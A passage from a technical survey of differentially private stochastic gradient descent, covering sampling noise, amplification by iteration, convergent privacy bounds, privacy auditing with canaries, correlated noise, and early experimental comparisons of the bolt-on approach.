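It holds because the function $p^a q^{1-a}$ is convex in $p$ and $q$ together, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence for batch $j$ is at most $a\Delta_j^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The whole algorithm therefore has a Rényi divergence of at most

$$\frac{1}{a-1}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp\!\left(\frac{a(a-1)\Delta_j^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right).$$

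Adding $\ln(1/\delta)/(a-1)$ converts this to an ordinary epsilon.

The possible gain is modest because the exponential gives most weight to the worst positions. The average is at least $1/M$ times its largest term, so the formula can lower epsilon by at most $\ln M/(a-1)$ at any order $a$. If the noise is 4.9 times the largest $\Delta_j$ and every position is as bad as the worst, epsilon is 1 at delta = $10^{-5}$. With 200 batches, the formula could not bring that epsilon below 0.74 even if the record had no effect in 199 of them.

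A record's position often hardly matters. In both of Wu and colleagues' algorithms, the sensitivity bound is the same for every position, so position offers no privacy gain. In their tests, Chen and colleagues used regularisation of 0.001 and split 40,000 records into ten batches of 4,000. At a step size of 1, a record in the first batch leaves a gap less than 1% smaller than a record in the last.

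Averaging makes a record's position in the pass more important. Every few passes, Chen and colleagues' algorithm replaces the current weights with the average of the recent ones. A record in the first batch of a pass affects every set of weights in that pass's average, but a record in the last batch affects only one. If shared steps barely shrink the gap, $\Delta_j$ falls linearly from the first batch to the last. For one averaged pass of 200 batches, the formula lowers epsilon from 1 to 0.87.

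This proof still compares runs under the same permutation. It uses the fact that most permutations lead to a smaller gap, but doesn't use the possibility that one permutation on $D$ gives the same weights as another on $D'$. If the permutation leaks, the developer must use the largest $\Delta_j$, which gives a valid guarantee with a somewhat larger epsilon.

### Secret sampling needs added noise

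DP-SGD relies on subsampling to amplify privacy, but the amplification theorem in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) applies only to a step that already has a privacy guarantee. The Gaussian noise provides that guarantee, and sampling strengthens it.

Without noise, sampling gives very little privacy. A noiseless step that uses every record satisfies the definition only with delta = 1, which is no protection. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) proves that sampling a fraction $q$ of the records multiplies the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, by at most $q$, and that this bound cannot be improved in general. The delta of a noiseless step with $q = 0.01$ can therefore be as high as 0.01, a thousand times a typical target of $10^{-5}$. After 100 such steps with independent samples,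 SGD has used a given record with probability 63%.

Newer versions of DP-SGD keep this division of labour. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) analyses a random-allocation algorithm in which a step that receives no records still adds noise and updates the model.

The privacy calculation accounts for the secrecy of the sample, but not for the variation that sampling adds to the gradient. Dörmann, Frisk and colleagues argue in *Not all noise is accounted equally* (2021) that this variation is wasted. In one of their experiments, adding Gaussian noise to full-batch gradient descent helped the model generalize as much as the sampling noise of small batches did. Since only the added noise lowers epsilon, they recommend larger batches and a higher noise multiplier. On CIFAR-10, they used 17% of the data per step and reached 70.1% accuracy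 at epsilon = 7.42. The previous best result was 66.2% at epsilon = 7.53, with at most 3.4% of the data per step.

### Measuring the variation between seeds

Hyland and Tople consider a hospital that trains a model on patient records, keeps the seed secret and publishes only the final weights. They model those weights as an average that depends on the data plus normal noise from the seed, with the same standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for every weight. SGD itself then becomes a Gaussian mechanism, and the classical rule gives what they call its intrinsic epsilon:

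$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\sigma_i} .$$

If the target epsilon requires noise with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{target}}$, the developer adds only the missing noise, with standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{target}}^2 - \sigma_i^2}$, because the variances of independent normal variables add. If $\sigma_i$ is already at least $\sigma_{\text{target}}$, the developer adds nothing.

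To estimate $\sigma_i$ and the sensitivity, they trained about 138,000 models on four datasets with two classes each: planes and birds from CIFAR-10, the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, census records labelled by income (Adult) and map data labelled by forest type (Forest). The models were logistic regressions with 50 to 101 weights and networks with one hidden layer and 511 to 817 weights. Some runs differed only in the seed. Others used the same seed, but each replaced a different record in the dataset with the same substitute. Delta was one divided by the square of the number of training records.

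| | CIFAR-10 pair | MNIST pair | Adult | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | 9,000 | 10,397 | 29,305 | 378,783 |
| **Logistic regression** | | | | |
| Sensitivity from the bolt-on formula | 0.314 | 0.252 | 0.164 | 0.063 |
| Largest measured gap | 0.057 | 0.059 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Spread between seeds, $\sigma_i$ | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Intrinsic epsilon, formula | 23.10 | 18.17 | 9.77 | 3.95 |
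| Intrinsic epsilon, measured gap | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.13 | 1.25 |
| **Small networks** | | | | |
| Largest measured gap | 4.81 | 7.69 | 3.89 | 3.31 |
| Spread between seeds, $\sigma_i$ | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Intrinsic epsilon, measured gap | 65.9 | 66.0 | 87.1 | 42.9 |

For logistic regression, the formula's sensitivity was roughly three to six times the largest gap that Hyland and Tople observed from changing one record. They also found that changing the seed almost always moved the weights further than changing a record, but this comparison overstates how well the seed's randomness hides a record. Two CIFAR-10 regressions with different seeds were typically about 0.84 apart, 15 times the largest measured gap, but that distance combines the variation in 51 weights. Only noise in the direction that the record shifts the weights helps hide it, and the spread in that direction was just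 1.5 times the gap.

If the intrinsic epsilon is $\varepsilon_i$, a developer targeting epsilon = 1 still has to add a fraction $\sqrt{1 - 1/\varepsilon_i^2}$ of the full noise. With the formula's sensitivity, that saves 3% of the noise on Forest and 0.1% on the CIFAR-10 pair. With the measured gaps, it saves 40% and 3%. The method closed 0.03% to 6.5% of the accuracy difference from a noiseless model when it used the formula, and 2.5% to 36% when it used the measured gaps. Hyland and Tople left the networks out of this comparison because the noise they needed tended to ruin them.

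### Weaknesses of the measured epsilon

Some of the problems are easy to correct. The classical rule is proved only for epsilon below 1, and every value in the table is higher. Hyland and Tople acknowledge this and treat their figures as expressing the ratio of sensitivity to spread. If the noise were normal, Balle and Wang's exact condition would lower the Forest regression's epsilon from 3.95 to about 3.7 and raise the Forest network's from 43 to about 57.

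The sensitivities in the table also count incomplete passes as fractions. The Forest regressions stopped after 1.11 passes, so SGD had used some records twice. The correct sensitivity bound for Forest is 0.113 instead of 0.063, which raises the intrinsic epsilon from 3.95 to about 7.1. With this correction, epsilon ranges from about 7 to 26 over the four datasets.

Using the measured gap is a more serious problem, because it gives only a lower bound on the sensitivity. The experiments covered a small share of the possible pairs of datasets and always substituted the same ordinary training example, not the worst possible record. Hyland and Tople say they probably underestimate the sensitivity slightly. Their estimates of the largest gap were less stable than their estimates of $\sigma_i$, which settled after about 40 seeds.

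Both quantities also depend on the data, so noise based on them can leak information. Hyland and Tople therefore assume that the developer can estimate them on a similar public dataset. To support this, they show that $\sigma_i$ hardly changes when one record does. Across 100 versions of the CIFAR-10 pair, the estimates agreed to seven decimal places. But a public dataset differs from the private one in far more than one record. Even preparing the same MNIST images in three different ways changed $\sigma_i$ from 0.085 to 0.115.

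The assumption of normal noise is the hardest to defend. Hyland and Tople tested each weight separately and found that most were consistent with a normal distribution. As they point out, this is necessary but not sufficient for the weights to be jointly normal. Their deltas are also between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-11}$ or even lower, and thousands of runs are too few to check whether the noise is still normal for outcomes that rare.

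Even normally distributed noise may be much weaker in one direction than in others. Suppose the seed varies 49 weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a fiftieth with 0.001. If a record moves the fiftieth weight by 0.01, the shift is ten times as large as the noise in that weight, and an observer can detect it almost every time. Pooling the weights, as Hyland and Tople do, gives $\sigma_i = 0.099$, about ten times the shift, which makes the record seem well hidden when it isn't.

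Hyland and Tople state that their results "do *not* constitute a privacy guarantee for SGD in any case". They suggest that future work could add to delta the probability that the assumptions fail. In an appendix, they derive an upper limit on how far apart two seeds can drive the weights. That limit is far above the sensitivity, but a privacy guarantee requires a lower limit, which they consider "likely zero" in general because the variation between seeds can disappear when a model overfits or converges to a unique minimum.

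### A dataset with one informative record

The one-feature logistic regression that exposed the mini-batch error also shows that the lower limit can be zero. As before, 9,999 of the 10,000 records have the feature value 0, and the last has the value 1 and a label of +1 or −1. This label is now secret. Without regularisation, the 9,999 records have zero gradient, so they never move the weight, which starts at 0.

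With batches of 50, a step size of 0.01 and ten passes, this record moves the weight by about 0.0001 per pass. The final weight is about 0.001 if the label is +1 and −0.001 if it is −1. The permutation affects when each move happens but not its size, so every seed gives exactly the same final weight. Anyone who sees the weight can read the label from its sign, so no differential privacy guarantee holds for any finite epsilon with delta below 1.

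Noise in other weights does not hide the last record's effect. If the model also has a bias, a weight that applies to every record, the other 9,999 records move it, and its final value varies with the seed. That variation slightly changes how far the last record moves the feature's weight, but never the direction. Real data can contain such records too, for example when each country of birth has its own feature and only one person in the dataset was born in a particular country. Apart from any regularisation, only that person's record moves that country's weight.

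A secret random initial weight would partly hide the label. Hyland and Tople used the default in the Keras library, which for 100 features and one output draws each weight uniformly between about −0.24 and 0.24. Changing the label then shifts the range of possible final weights by only 0.002. About 0.4% of the time, the final weight has a value that only one label could produce, so delta is at least about 0.004. Normally distributed initial weights would avoid these sharp cutoffs and, in this example, act much like output perturbation. But training with a strongly convex loss gradually erases the effect of the initial weights, so this protection disappears.

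The example works because sampling noise is made up of gradients. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) writes the noise in an SGD step as a matrix of all the examples' gradients multiplied by a random vector that depends only on which examples are in the batch. The noise is therefore zero where the gradients are zero. A privacy mechanism needs noise that does not depend on what the other records contain.

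### When sampling noise is enough

Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, studied when sampling noise alone gives differential privacy. In federated learning, several users train a shared model by sending in updates computed on their own data. With secure aggregation, a form of encryption, the server sees only the sum of the updates. The other users' updates and the random choice of batches may be enough to hide a single record in that sum.

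They begin with a counterexample much like the one above. Three users' updates are zero in the last quarter of the coordinates, and a fourth user's are not. If the fourth user changes a record, the server can see the change in those coordinates exactly.

Their first theorem generalises this. If a new record's gradient has a component that no combination of the existing gradients can produce, any update with that component must have used the new record. A guarantee then requires delta to be at least the probability that the record is in the batch, which is 0.005 for a batch of 50 from 10,000 records.

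Meeting this condition is not enough for ordinary batches. A batch can be chosen in only finitely many ways, so a given dataset can produce only finitely many updates at a given step. Changing one record can lead to an update that the original dataset could not produce. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary sampling gives no privacy guarantee without added noise.

They do prove a guarantee for an unusual kind of sampling, in which every step uses all the records and multiplies each gradient by a normally distributed random weight. The sum is then normal, with a covariance matrix that depends on the gradients. For a single user with $m$ records, gradients clipped to length $C$ and a parameter $b$ that plays the part of the batch size, the Rényi divergence of order $a$ for one step is at most

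$$\left(\frac{2abC^2}{m^2} + \frac{aC^2}{(a-1)m}\right)\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min} - aC^2/m},$$

provided that $\lambda_{\min}$, the variance of the gradients in the direction where they vary least, is greater than $aC^2/m$. With several users, their smallest variances add up.

This condition is hard to meet. The gradients' variances in all $d$ directions add up to at most $C^2$, so $\lambda_{\min}$ is at most $C^2/d$, and the formula applies only when there are more than $a$ records for every weight in the model. Even in the ideal case, where the gradients are spread evenly across all directions, the guarantee is weak. With 50 weights, 10,000 records and $b = 50$, adding up the divergence over 2,000 steps gives an epsilon of about 14 at delta = $10^{-5}$.

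Neural networks usually fail the condition. The gradients of $m$ records can vary in at most $m$ directions, and most networks have more weights than training records. For example, the MNIST network of Abadi and colleagues had about 71,000 weights and 60,000 training images, so the sampling noise was zero in at least 11,000 directions. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for gradients that all lie in a smaller subspace, but the gradient of any possible replacement record must also lie in that subspace. To check this, the server would need the individual gradients that secure aggregation is meant to hide.

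They also tested a version of Hyland and Tople's idea in which each user computes how much the gradients vary in every direction and adds the missing noise only where the variance is below a set minimum. On MNIST with 50 users, this was more accurate at the same epsilon than ordinary batches with equal noise in all directions. But full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise, was simpler and more accurate than both when they added ordinary Gaussian noise of a known size.

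Existing randomness can also count as privacy under a weaker definition. Statistical privacy assumes that the attacker knows only the probability distribution the records come from, so uncertainty about the other records acts as noise. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) analyzes this for queries about the share of records with some property. If each of 10,000 records has the property with probability 1/2, the share has a standard deviation of 0.005 without any added noise, which is 50 times the 0.0001 by which one record can change it.

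Under this definition, sampling can weaken privacy as well as strengthen it. A random sample of 100 records includes a given person only 1% of the time, but the variation in the answer is only 5 times the influence of one sampled record. *Improving Statistical Privacy by Subsampling* (2025) proves an amplification formula like the one for differential privacy, but it starts from the weaker privacy of a database the size of the sample. Sampling therefore helps only when the lower chance of being included outweighs this loss. The definition also doesn't protect the one informative record among 10,000 if such a dataset is very unlikely under the assumed distribution.

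## What the observer sees: every step or only the final weights

The usual privacy calculation for DP-SGD adds up the privacy loss of every step, as if the developer published all the intermediate weights, but most developers publish only the final weights. The bolt-on guarantee covers only the final weights, because the weights have no noise until training ends. If DP-SGD also keeps its intermediate weights secret, the noise from later steps helps hide a record used earlier, so the same noise may justify a smaller epsilon. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) points out that this also allows better accuracy at the same epsilon.

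A linear loss shows how much privacy can be gained by revealing only the final weights, because the gradients and noise from all steps add up. Suppose DP-SGD makes $k$ passes in a fixed, public order, and one record can change a batch's gradient sum by at most $S$. Over the whole run, the record shifts the total by at most $kS$, while the noise from $T$ steps with multiplier $z_s$ has a standard deviation of $z_s S\sqrt{T}$. To an observer who sees only the final weights, the run is therefore equivalent to one Gaussian release with multiplier $z_s\sqrt{T}/k$.

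For the earlier example with 2,000 steps, ten passes and epsilon = 0.5, this lowers the required multiplier per step from 25.5 to 1.8. The noise on each final weight falls from 0.46 to 0.032, the same as in the bolt-on approach.

Secret random batches already reduce the noise to about that level, so hiding the intermediate weights as well may add little. In Abadi and colleagues' run of 10,000 steps, a record takes part in about 100 steps. With a noise multiplier of 4, the total noise has a standard deviation of 400 times the clipping threshold. For a linear loss, the effective multiplier is therefore about 4 if the observer sees only the final weights, and 3.9 if the observer sees every step. Hiding the intermediate weights helps much more when each step has little noise.

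### Amplification by iteration

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, proved a similar result for convex, smooth losses. They analysed one pass that uses a single record per step, in a known order, with a step size of at most $2/\beta$. Under these conditions, as in the bolt-on proof, applying the same step to two weight vectors never moves them farther apart.

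For replace-one neighbours and a noise multiplier $z$, the Rényi divergence of order $a$ for the record used at step $t$ of $m$ is at most

$$\frac{a}{2z^2\,(m+1-t)} .$$

This is the divergence of one Gaussian release with noise multiplier $z\sqrt{m+1-t}$. With $z = 1$ and delta = $10^{-5}$, the standard conversion gives epsilon = 5.3 for the last record and 0.48 for a record used 99 steps earlier. The multiplier excludes noise added before the record's turn, because a curved loss may erase that noise before the record is used.

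The proof uses a shifted divergence, which is the smallest Rényi divergence that remains after moving one distribution's probability mass by up to a given distance. Just before the noise at step $t$, the two runs differ by a shift of at most $2\eta L$. The proof then applies two rules:

1. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\nu$ to the weights can remove any length $c$ from the shift, at a cost of $ac^2/(2\nu^2)$ in divergence.
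2. A shared gradient step increases neither the shift nor the divergence.

Let $r = m+1-t$ be the number of noise vectors from step $t$ onwards. Each one removes $1/r$ of the shift, which increases the divergence bound by $1/r^2$ of the amount that removing the whole shift in one step would. Together, the $r$ vectors therefore increase the bound by $1/r$ of that amount. No shift remains at the end, so the result bounds the ordinary Rényi divergence between the final weights.

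The order of the records can be public. This is useful when the data are stored on many people's devices and an observer can see who takes part in each step. The model must still stay secret until enough later steps have added noise.

This argument does not improve the privacy bound for the last record. Feldman and colleagues suggest ending the pass with public records, whose steps add noise that protects the private ones. With $p$ public records, the error from the noise falls by a factor of about $\sqrt{p}$. Another option is to stop after a random number of steps. With enough noise per step, this lowers the bound to $a\ln m/(z^2m)$ for every record, because any given record is rarely among the last ones used.

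### When the privacy cost stops growing

These bounds still grow without limit as the number of training passes increases. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the growth stops if the weights stay in a bounded set.

Their theorem covers convex, $\beta$-smooth and $L$-Lipschitz losses on a convex set of diameter $D$. The algorithm draws random batches of size $b$, adds noise with standard deviation $s$ to each average gradient, uses a step size $\eta \le 2/\beta$ and projects the weights back into the set after every step. Up to a constant factor, the Rényi divergence of the final weights is at most

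$$\frac{aL^2}{m^2s^2}\,\min\{T, \bar T\}, \qquad \bar T = \frac{Dm}{L\eta} .$$

Until step $\bar T$, the bound is the usual one from composition. After that, more training adds no privacy loss. The closed formula requires a noise multiplier of at least about 5.7 per step and a limited range of orders $a$, but developers can compute the bound numerically for other values.

Each batch includes the changed record with probability $b/m$, and when it does, that step pushes the two runs apart by a distance of order $\eta L/b$. The gap therefore grows by about $\eta L/m$ per step on average and reaches $D$, the largest gap possible, after about $\bar T$ steps, which explains the threshold.

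The proof covers only the last $R$ steps. It assumes that the two runs begin those steps as far apart as the set allows, at distance $D$, and splits the noise of each step into two parts. One part hides the changed record's gradients, with a total privacy loss proportional to $R/m^2$. The other part hides the initial gap $D$ through amplification by iteration, with a privacy loss proportional to $D^2/(\eta^2L^2R)$. The sum of the two losses is smallest when $R$ is on the order of $\bar T$, and it does not depend on the number of earlier steps.

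Altschuler and Talwar also proved a matching lower bound. In their example, every loss in the two datasets is zero, except for one record in one dataset, whose loss is linear. The weight follows a random walk on an interval and drifts towards one end only if that record is present. Therefore, no analysis can improve the upper bound by more than a constant factor for all losses of this kind.

In practice, a run can end long before it reaches the threshold $\bar T$. For the logistic regression example with 10,000 records, a step size of 0.01 and weights in a ball of radius 10, $\bar T$ is 20 million steps, while the run takes only 2,000. Even at the largest permitted step size of 2, $\bar T$ is 100,000 steps, or 500 passes.

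By that point, strong privacy also requires a lot of noise. For epsilon = 1 and delta = $10^{-5}$, using the constants in the proof, the noise that builds up over $\bar T$ steps in a flat direction has a standard deviation of about $20D$. Projection keeps the weights inside the set, but their position in that direction is almost random. The result is more useful when the loss is curved enough to keep the noise from building up.

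#### Strongly convex losses

Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, had already proved that the privacy loss converges for full-batch gradient descent on smooth, strongly convex losses. They treated the algorithm as a discrete version of Langevin diffusion, a continuous random process. Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, extended the result to mini-batches. Altschuler and Talwar reached the same result with their own method. For these losses, the threshold is about $1/(\eta\gamma)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, and the weights need not stay in a bounded set.

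A model with one weight, constant curvature $\gamma$ and full batches shows why. Each step multiplies the existing gap and noise by $1-\eta\gamma$, then adds a new contribution to each. Both settle at fixed sizes, so their ratio stops changing. The final weight therefore reveals no more than $(2-\eta\gamma)/(\eta\gamma)$ fully visible steps would, however long training lasts. For $\gamma = 0.01$, that is 199 steps with $\eta = 1$ and about 20,000 with $\eta = 0.01$.

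### Non-convex losses

If the loss is not convex, later steps can preserve or enlarge an early difference, as in the example above of a loss with two minima. Later noise hides that difference only if it is strong enough to move the weights from one minimum to the other.

*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which hiding the earlier weights brings no privacy benefit. The model has a single weight. At every step, the gradient depends on how strongly the latest noisy value indicates that the record is present, and it adds this evidence to a running total in the weight's higher digits, where later noise rarely disturbs it. Because clipping would limit a large gradient from one record, the gradient is split across 10 billion identical records.

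Annamalai trained 5,000 models with the record and 5,000 without it. An attack on the final weight alone matched the full epsilon at values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. DP-SGD's guarantee covers every loss function, so no general theorem can give a smaller epsilon just because the earlier weights are secret. But nobody would train a useful model with this loss, and Annamalai leaves open whether training with ordinary neural network losses can leak as much.

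Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, found that whether hiding the intermediate weights protects a record can depend on the batch size. They inserted the record's gradient only at the first step. In later steps, the other gradients were as large as clipping allowed, and their direction depended on which side of a threshold the weight lay. When batches were large relative to the noise, the final weight revealed as much about the record after 25 steps as after one. With smaller batches, some of this information was lost, but the rest remained. With a convex loss, it would have continued to fade.

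Some bounds are tighter when the intermediate weights are hidden, even for non-convex losses, but they require extra conditions. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge Even for Non-Convex Losses* (Asoodeh and Diaz, 2023) gave the first such bounds that stop growing as training continues, for SGD with projection or regularisation. Cebere and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic for large networks. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) extended convergent bounds to losses that are neither convex nor smooth.

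A convergent bound can still be too weak to use. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) gives the following limit on the Rényi divergence for smooth, non-convex losses on a set of diameter $D$:

$$\frac{8aC^2}{\theta m^2s^2} + \frac{a(1+\eta\beta)^2D^2}{2(1-\theta)\eta^2s^2},$$

where $\theta$ is the share of the noise variance that the proof assigns to the first term. The second term equals the privacy loss from hiding a gap of $(1+\eta\beta)D$ with the noise of a single step. For epsilon = 1 and delta = $10^{-5}$, that noise would need a standard deviation of at least about $5D$ on each weight. Every step would then scatter the weights across the whole set, so this bound has the same weakness as confining the final weights to a ball.

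### Auditing: measuring epsilon from below

A privacy proof gives an upper limit on epsilon, while an audit gives a lower limit. The auditor trains many models, some with a chosen record (the canary) and some without it, and runs an attack that guesses which models used the canary. Let FP be the share of false alarms and FN the share of missed canaries. Differential privacy requires $1 - \mathrm{FN} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FP} + \delta$, so

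$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FN}}{\mathrm{FP}} .$$

The auditor also has to allow for chance. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, calculated that even 1,000 correct guesses in 1,000 trials would establish only that epsilon is at least 5.6. In one of their tests, with a proven epsilon of 4, the attack detected 1.7% of canaries with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. These rates alone imply an epsilon of at least 2.1, but allowing for chance reduced that lower limit to 0.31. A low audit result can therefore be due to too few trials rather than good privacy.

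Nasr and colleagues compared six attackers on image datasets and on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. The table starts with the most powerful attacker.

| What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls | Measured lower limit on epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at every step | Inserted gradients and the whole dataset, with a step size of zero | 3.6, for a proven epsilon of 4 |
| Weights at every step | Inserted gradients, with ordinary data | Lower than with a chosen dataset |
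| Weights at every step | A new crafted example at each step | 0.37 on Purchase, for a proven epsilon of 2 |
| Weights at every step | One crafted example | 0.25 on Purchase, for a proven epsilon of 2 |
| Final model only | One crafted example | Slightly lower than with all the weights |
| Outputs of the final model | Nothing; the canary is an ordinary record | 0.31 on CIFAR-10, for a proven epsilon of 4 |

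The strongest attack shows that the standard analysis is nearly exact when the observer has every power the analysis allows. With a fixed crafted example, seeing all the intermediate weights helped the attacker only a little, and controlling the gradients helped more. But a weak attack is little evidence that the weights are private, and later researchers found much stronger attacks on the final weights.

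#### Audits of the final weights

Cebere and colleagues' attack inserted gradients along a single coordinate, then compared that coordinate's final value with its starting value. In a large network, the other examples' gradients hardly affect any one coordinate, so the inserted gradients stand out.

With the gradient inserted at each of 250 steps, the audit matched the proven epsilon on CIFAR-10. Hiding the intermediate weights therefore gives no extra privacy to a record that takes part in every step. The linear calculation gives the same result. Over $T$ steps, the shift grows by a factor of $T$ and the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$, exactly as if the observer had seen $T$ separate releases.

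They also inserted 250 gradients into longer runs, once every 5 or 25 steps, and the audited values fell below the proven value. Noise from the steps in between hides part of the shift. In the linear calculation, inserting a gradient every 25 steps makes the effective noise multiplier five times as large.

Other recent work has reduced the compute that audits need and made them stronger. One-run audits place many canaries in a single training run instead of training hundreds of models. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) used a better membership attack on final models trained on CIFAR-10 and raised the measured limit by up to three times. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that audits now come within about 30% of the proven epsilon in many settings, including some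 where the attacker sees only the final model. According to Annamalai, the audits that closely matched the proven epsilon on final models with ordinary losses were of runs without subsampling.

Modi and colleagues also showed how easily the results of an audit can change. They added a filter to DP-SGD that removes unusual records during training. The filter scores each record using only that record and the current private model, so neighbouring datasets remain neighbouring and the proven epsilon stays the same. With the filter in place, existing audits with planted images measured an epsilon near zero, and the model lost negligible accuracy.

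Either the filter improves privacy by more than the theory can prove, or the audits miss the remaining leaks. Canaries are usually mislabelled or unusual examples, the kind the filter removes. When the researchers designed canaries to evade the filter, the filter still lowered the measured epsilon, though not always to a negligible level.

### Adding noise after each phase

In 2020, Feldman, Koren and Talwar proposed a method that lies between output perturbation and DP-SGD. It divides the records into phases, each half as large as the one before. In each phase, it makes one pass of ordinary SGD over that phase's records, averages the weights and adds Gaussian noise to the average. The next phase starts from the noisy result with a quarter of the step size.

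For a convex, smooth loss, the bolt-on bound for one pass applies within each phase, so replacing a record moves the average by at most $2L\eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is the phase's step size. Each record belongs to only one phase, so its privacy loss is that of a single Gaussian release. This guarantee assumes that an observer sees at most the noisy weights between phases, not the weights within a phase.

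With 10,000 records, the first phase uses 5,000. If $L = 1$ and the first step size is 0.01, the sensitivity is 0.02. For epsilon = 0.5 and delta = $10^{-5}$, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.14 after the first phase, 0.035 after the second and 0.009 after the third. Later phases can therefore correct much of the error from the early noise while adding less noise themselves. The method depends on convexity and uses each record only once.

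### Noise that cancels earlier noise

Correlated noise works for any loss, even if the observer sees every step. Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *Back to Square Roots*, describe a version that clips gradients as in DP-SGD but stores recent noise vectors and later subtracts part of them. In a small example, the noise at step $t$ is

$$Z_t - \tfrac{1}{2}Z_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{8}Z_{t-2} .$$

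Each noise vector enters the weights in full, then loses 1/2 of its original size in the next step and 1/8 of its original size in the step after that, leaving 3/8.

Let $x$ be the sequence of clipped gradient sums, $Z$ the sequence of independent noise vectors and $C^{-1}$ the matrix that mixes the noise. The observer sees $x + C^{-1}Z$. Multiplying by $C$ turns this into $Cx + Z$, which contains the same information. The whole run therefore has the same privacy loss as one Gaussian release of $Cx$, and this remains true when each gradient depends on earlier noisy results.

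The cancellation increases the sensitivity. For a record used once, the sensitivity of $Cx$ in the small example is 1.23 times that of a single gradient sum, so the independent noise vectors must be 23% larger. The total remaining noise is still less than half as large as with independent noise, since $1.23 \times 3/8 = 0.46$.

If each step cancelled all the earlier noise, the weights would contain only the newest noise vector, as if the developer had applied output perturbation after every step. But a changed record would shift all the later weights that the observer sees, so over 200 steps the noise would have to be $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ times as large. The final weights would then be no less noisy than with independent noise. The sequence $1, -1/2, -1/8, -1/16, \dots$, which comes from the square root of the matrix that adds up the gradients, is a compromise between independent noise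 and full cancellation.

The next table compares the noise on the final weights after one pass of 200 steps, in a public order and with a linear loss. The values are scaled so that the bolt-on noise for the same epsilon and delta equals 1.

| Method | What the observer may see | Noise on the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise at every step | Every step | 14.1 |
| Correlated noise, three terms | Every step | 6.6 |
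| Correlated noise, full sequence | Every step | 2.8 |
| Bolt-on approach | Final weights only | 1 |

Using the full sequence requires storing all earlier noise vectors, which takes too much memory for a large model. Kalinin and colleagues keep only the first few terms and prove that, with a suitable number of them, the error over several passes grows no faster than it would with the best possible correlation. They also report that Google has used correlated noise to train language models for its users' devices.

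*Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) adapts the noise correlations to the curvature of the loss. Curvature already removes some of the earlier noise, so the best amount of cancellation depends on how sharply the loss curves. The paper's convergence theorem also covers non-convex losses, and bounds the average squared gradient norm by one term that shrinks as training continues and another that depends on the remaining noise.

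## Accuracy and running cost in experiments

For a linear loss, adding noise once to the final weights leaves about as much noise in the model as adding it at every step with secret random batches. In real training the loss is curved, computing time is limited and someone has to choose the settings, so only experiments can show which method gives better models.

### The first tests of the bolt-on approach

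Wu and colleagues added three private versions of SGD to Bismarck, which runs inside the PostgreSQL database system. One was the bolt-on approach. The other two were the 2013 method of Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate and the 2014 method of Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, which both add noise at every step. Wu and colleagues adapted these two methods to run for a small number of passes, and lowered the 2014 method's noise to suit the shorter run.

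They trained logistic regressions and support vector machines with the rounded loss on three main datasets: MNIST (60,000 training images, projected to 50 features), Protein (72,876 records with 74 features) and Forest Covertype (498,010 records with 54 features). MNIST has ten classes, so they trained a separate yes-or-no model for each digit and gave each model a tenth of the total epsilon.

The bolt-on approach was the most accurate private method in every test. For logistic regression with settings chosen on public data, its test accuracy was up to four times that of the older methods. With privately chosen settings, it was up to 3.5 times that of the 2014 method and up to 3 times that of the 2013 method. For support vector machines on MNIST, it was up to six times that of the 2014 method.

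A factor of four means that the older method was right at most 25% of the time. The result almost certainly comes from MNIST, because guessing is right 10% of the time there but about 50% of the time on a dataset with two classes. The differences on the other datasets were smaller. On Protein, which logistic regression fits well, the 2014 method came very close to the bolt-on approach. On Forest Covertype, the bolt-on approach nearly matched ordinary SGD at an epsilon of about 0.05, while the 2014 method did so only above 0.4.

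A rough calculation for $\delta = 0$ shows why the 2013 method did so badly. Over ten passes it uses each record ten times, so each step can use only a tenth of epsilon. If the loss is linear and both methods use the same constant step size, each step adds as much noise to the weights as the bolt-on approach adds in total. With 60,000 images and batches of 50, ten passes take 12,000 steps. The noise is independent across steps, so it adds up to $\sqrt{12{,}000} \approx 110$ times the bolt-on noise.

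#### Passes and batch size

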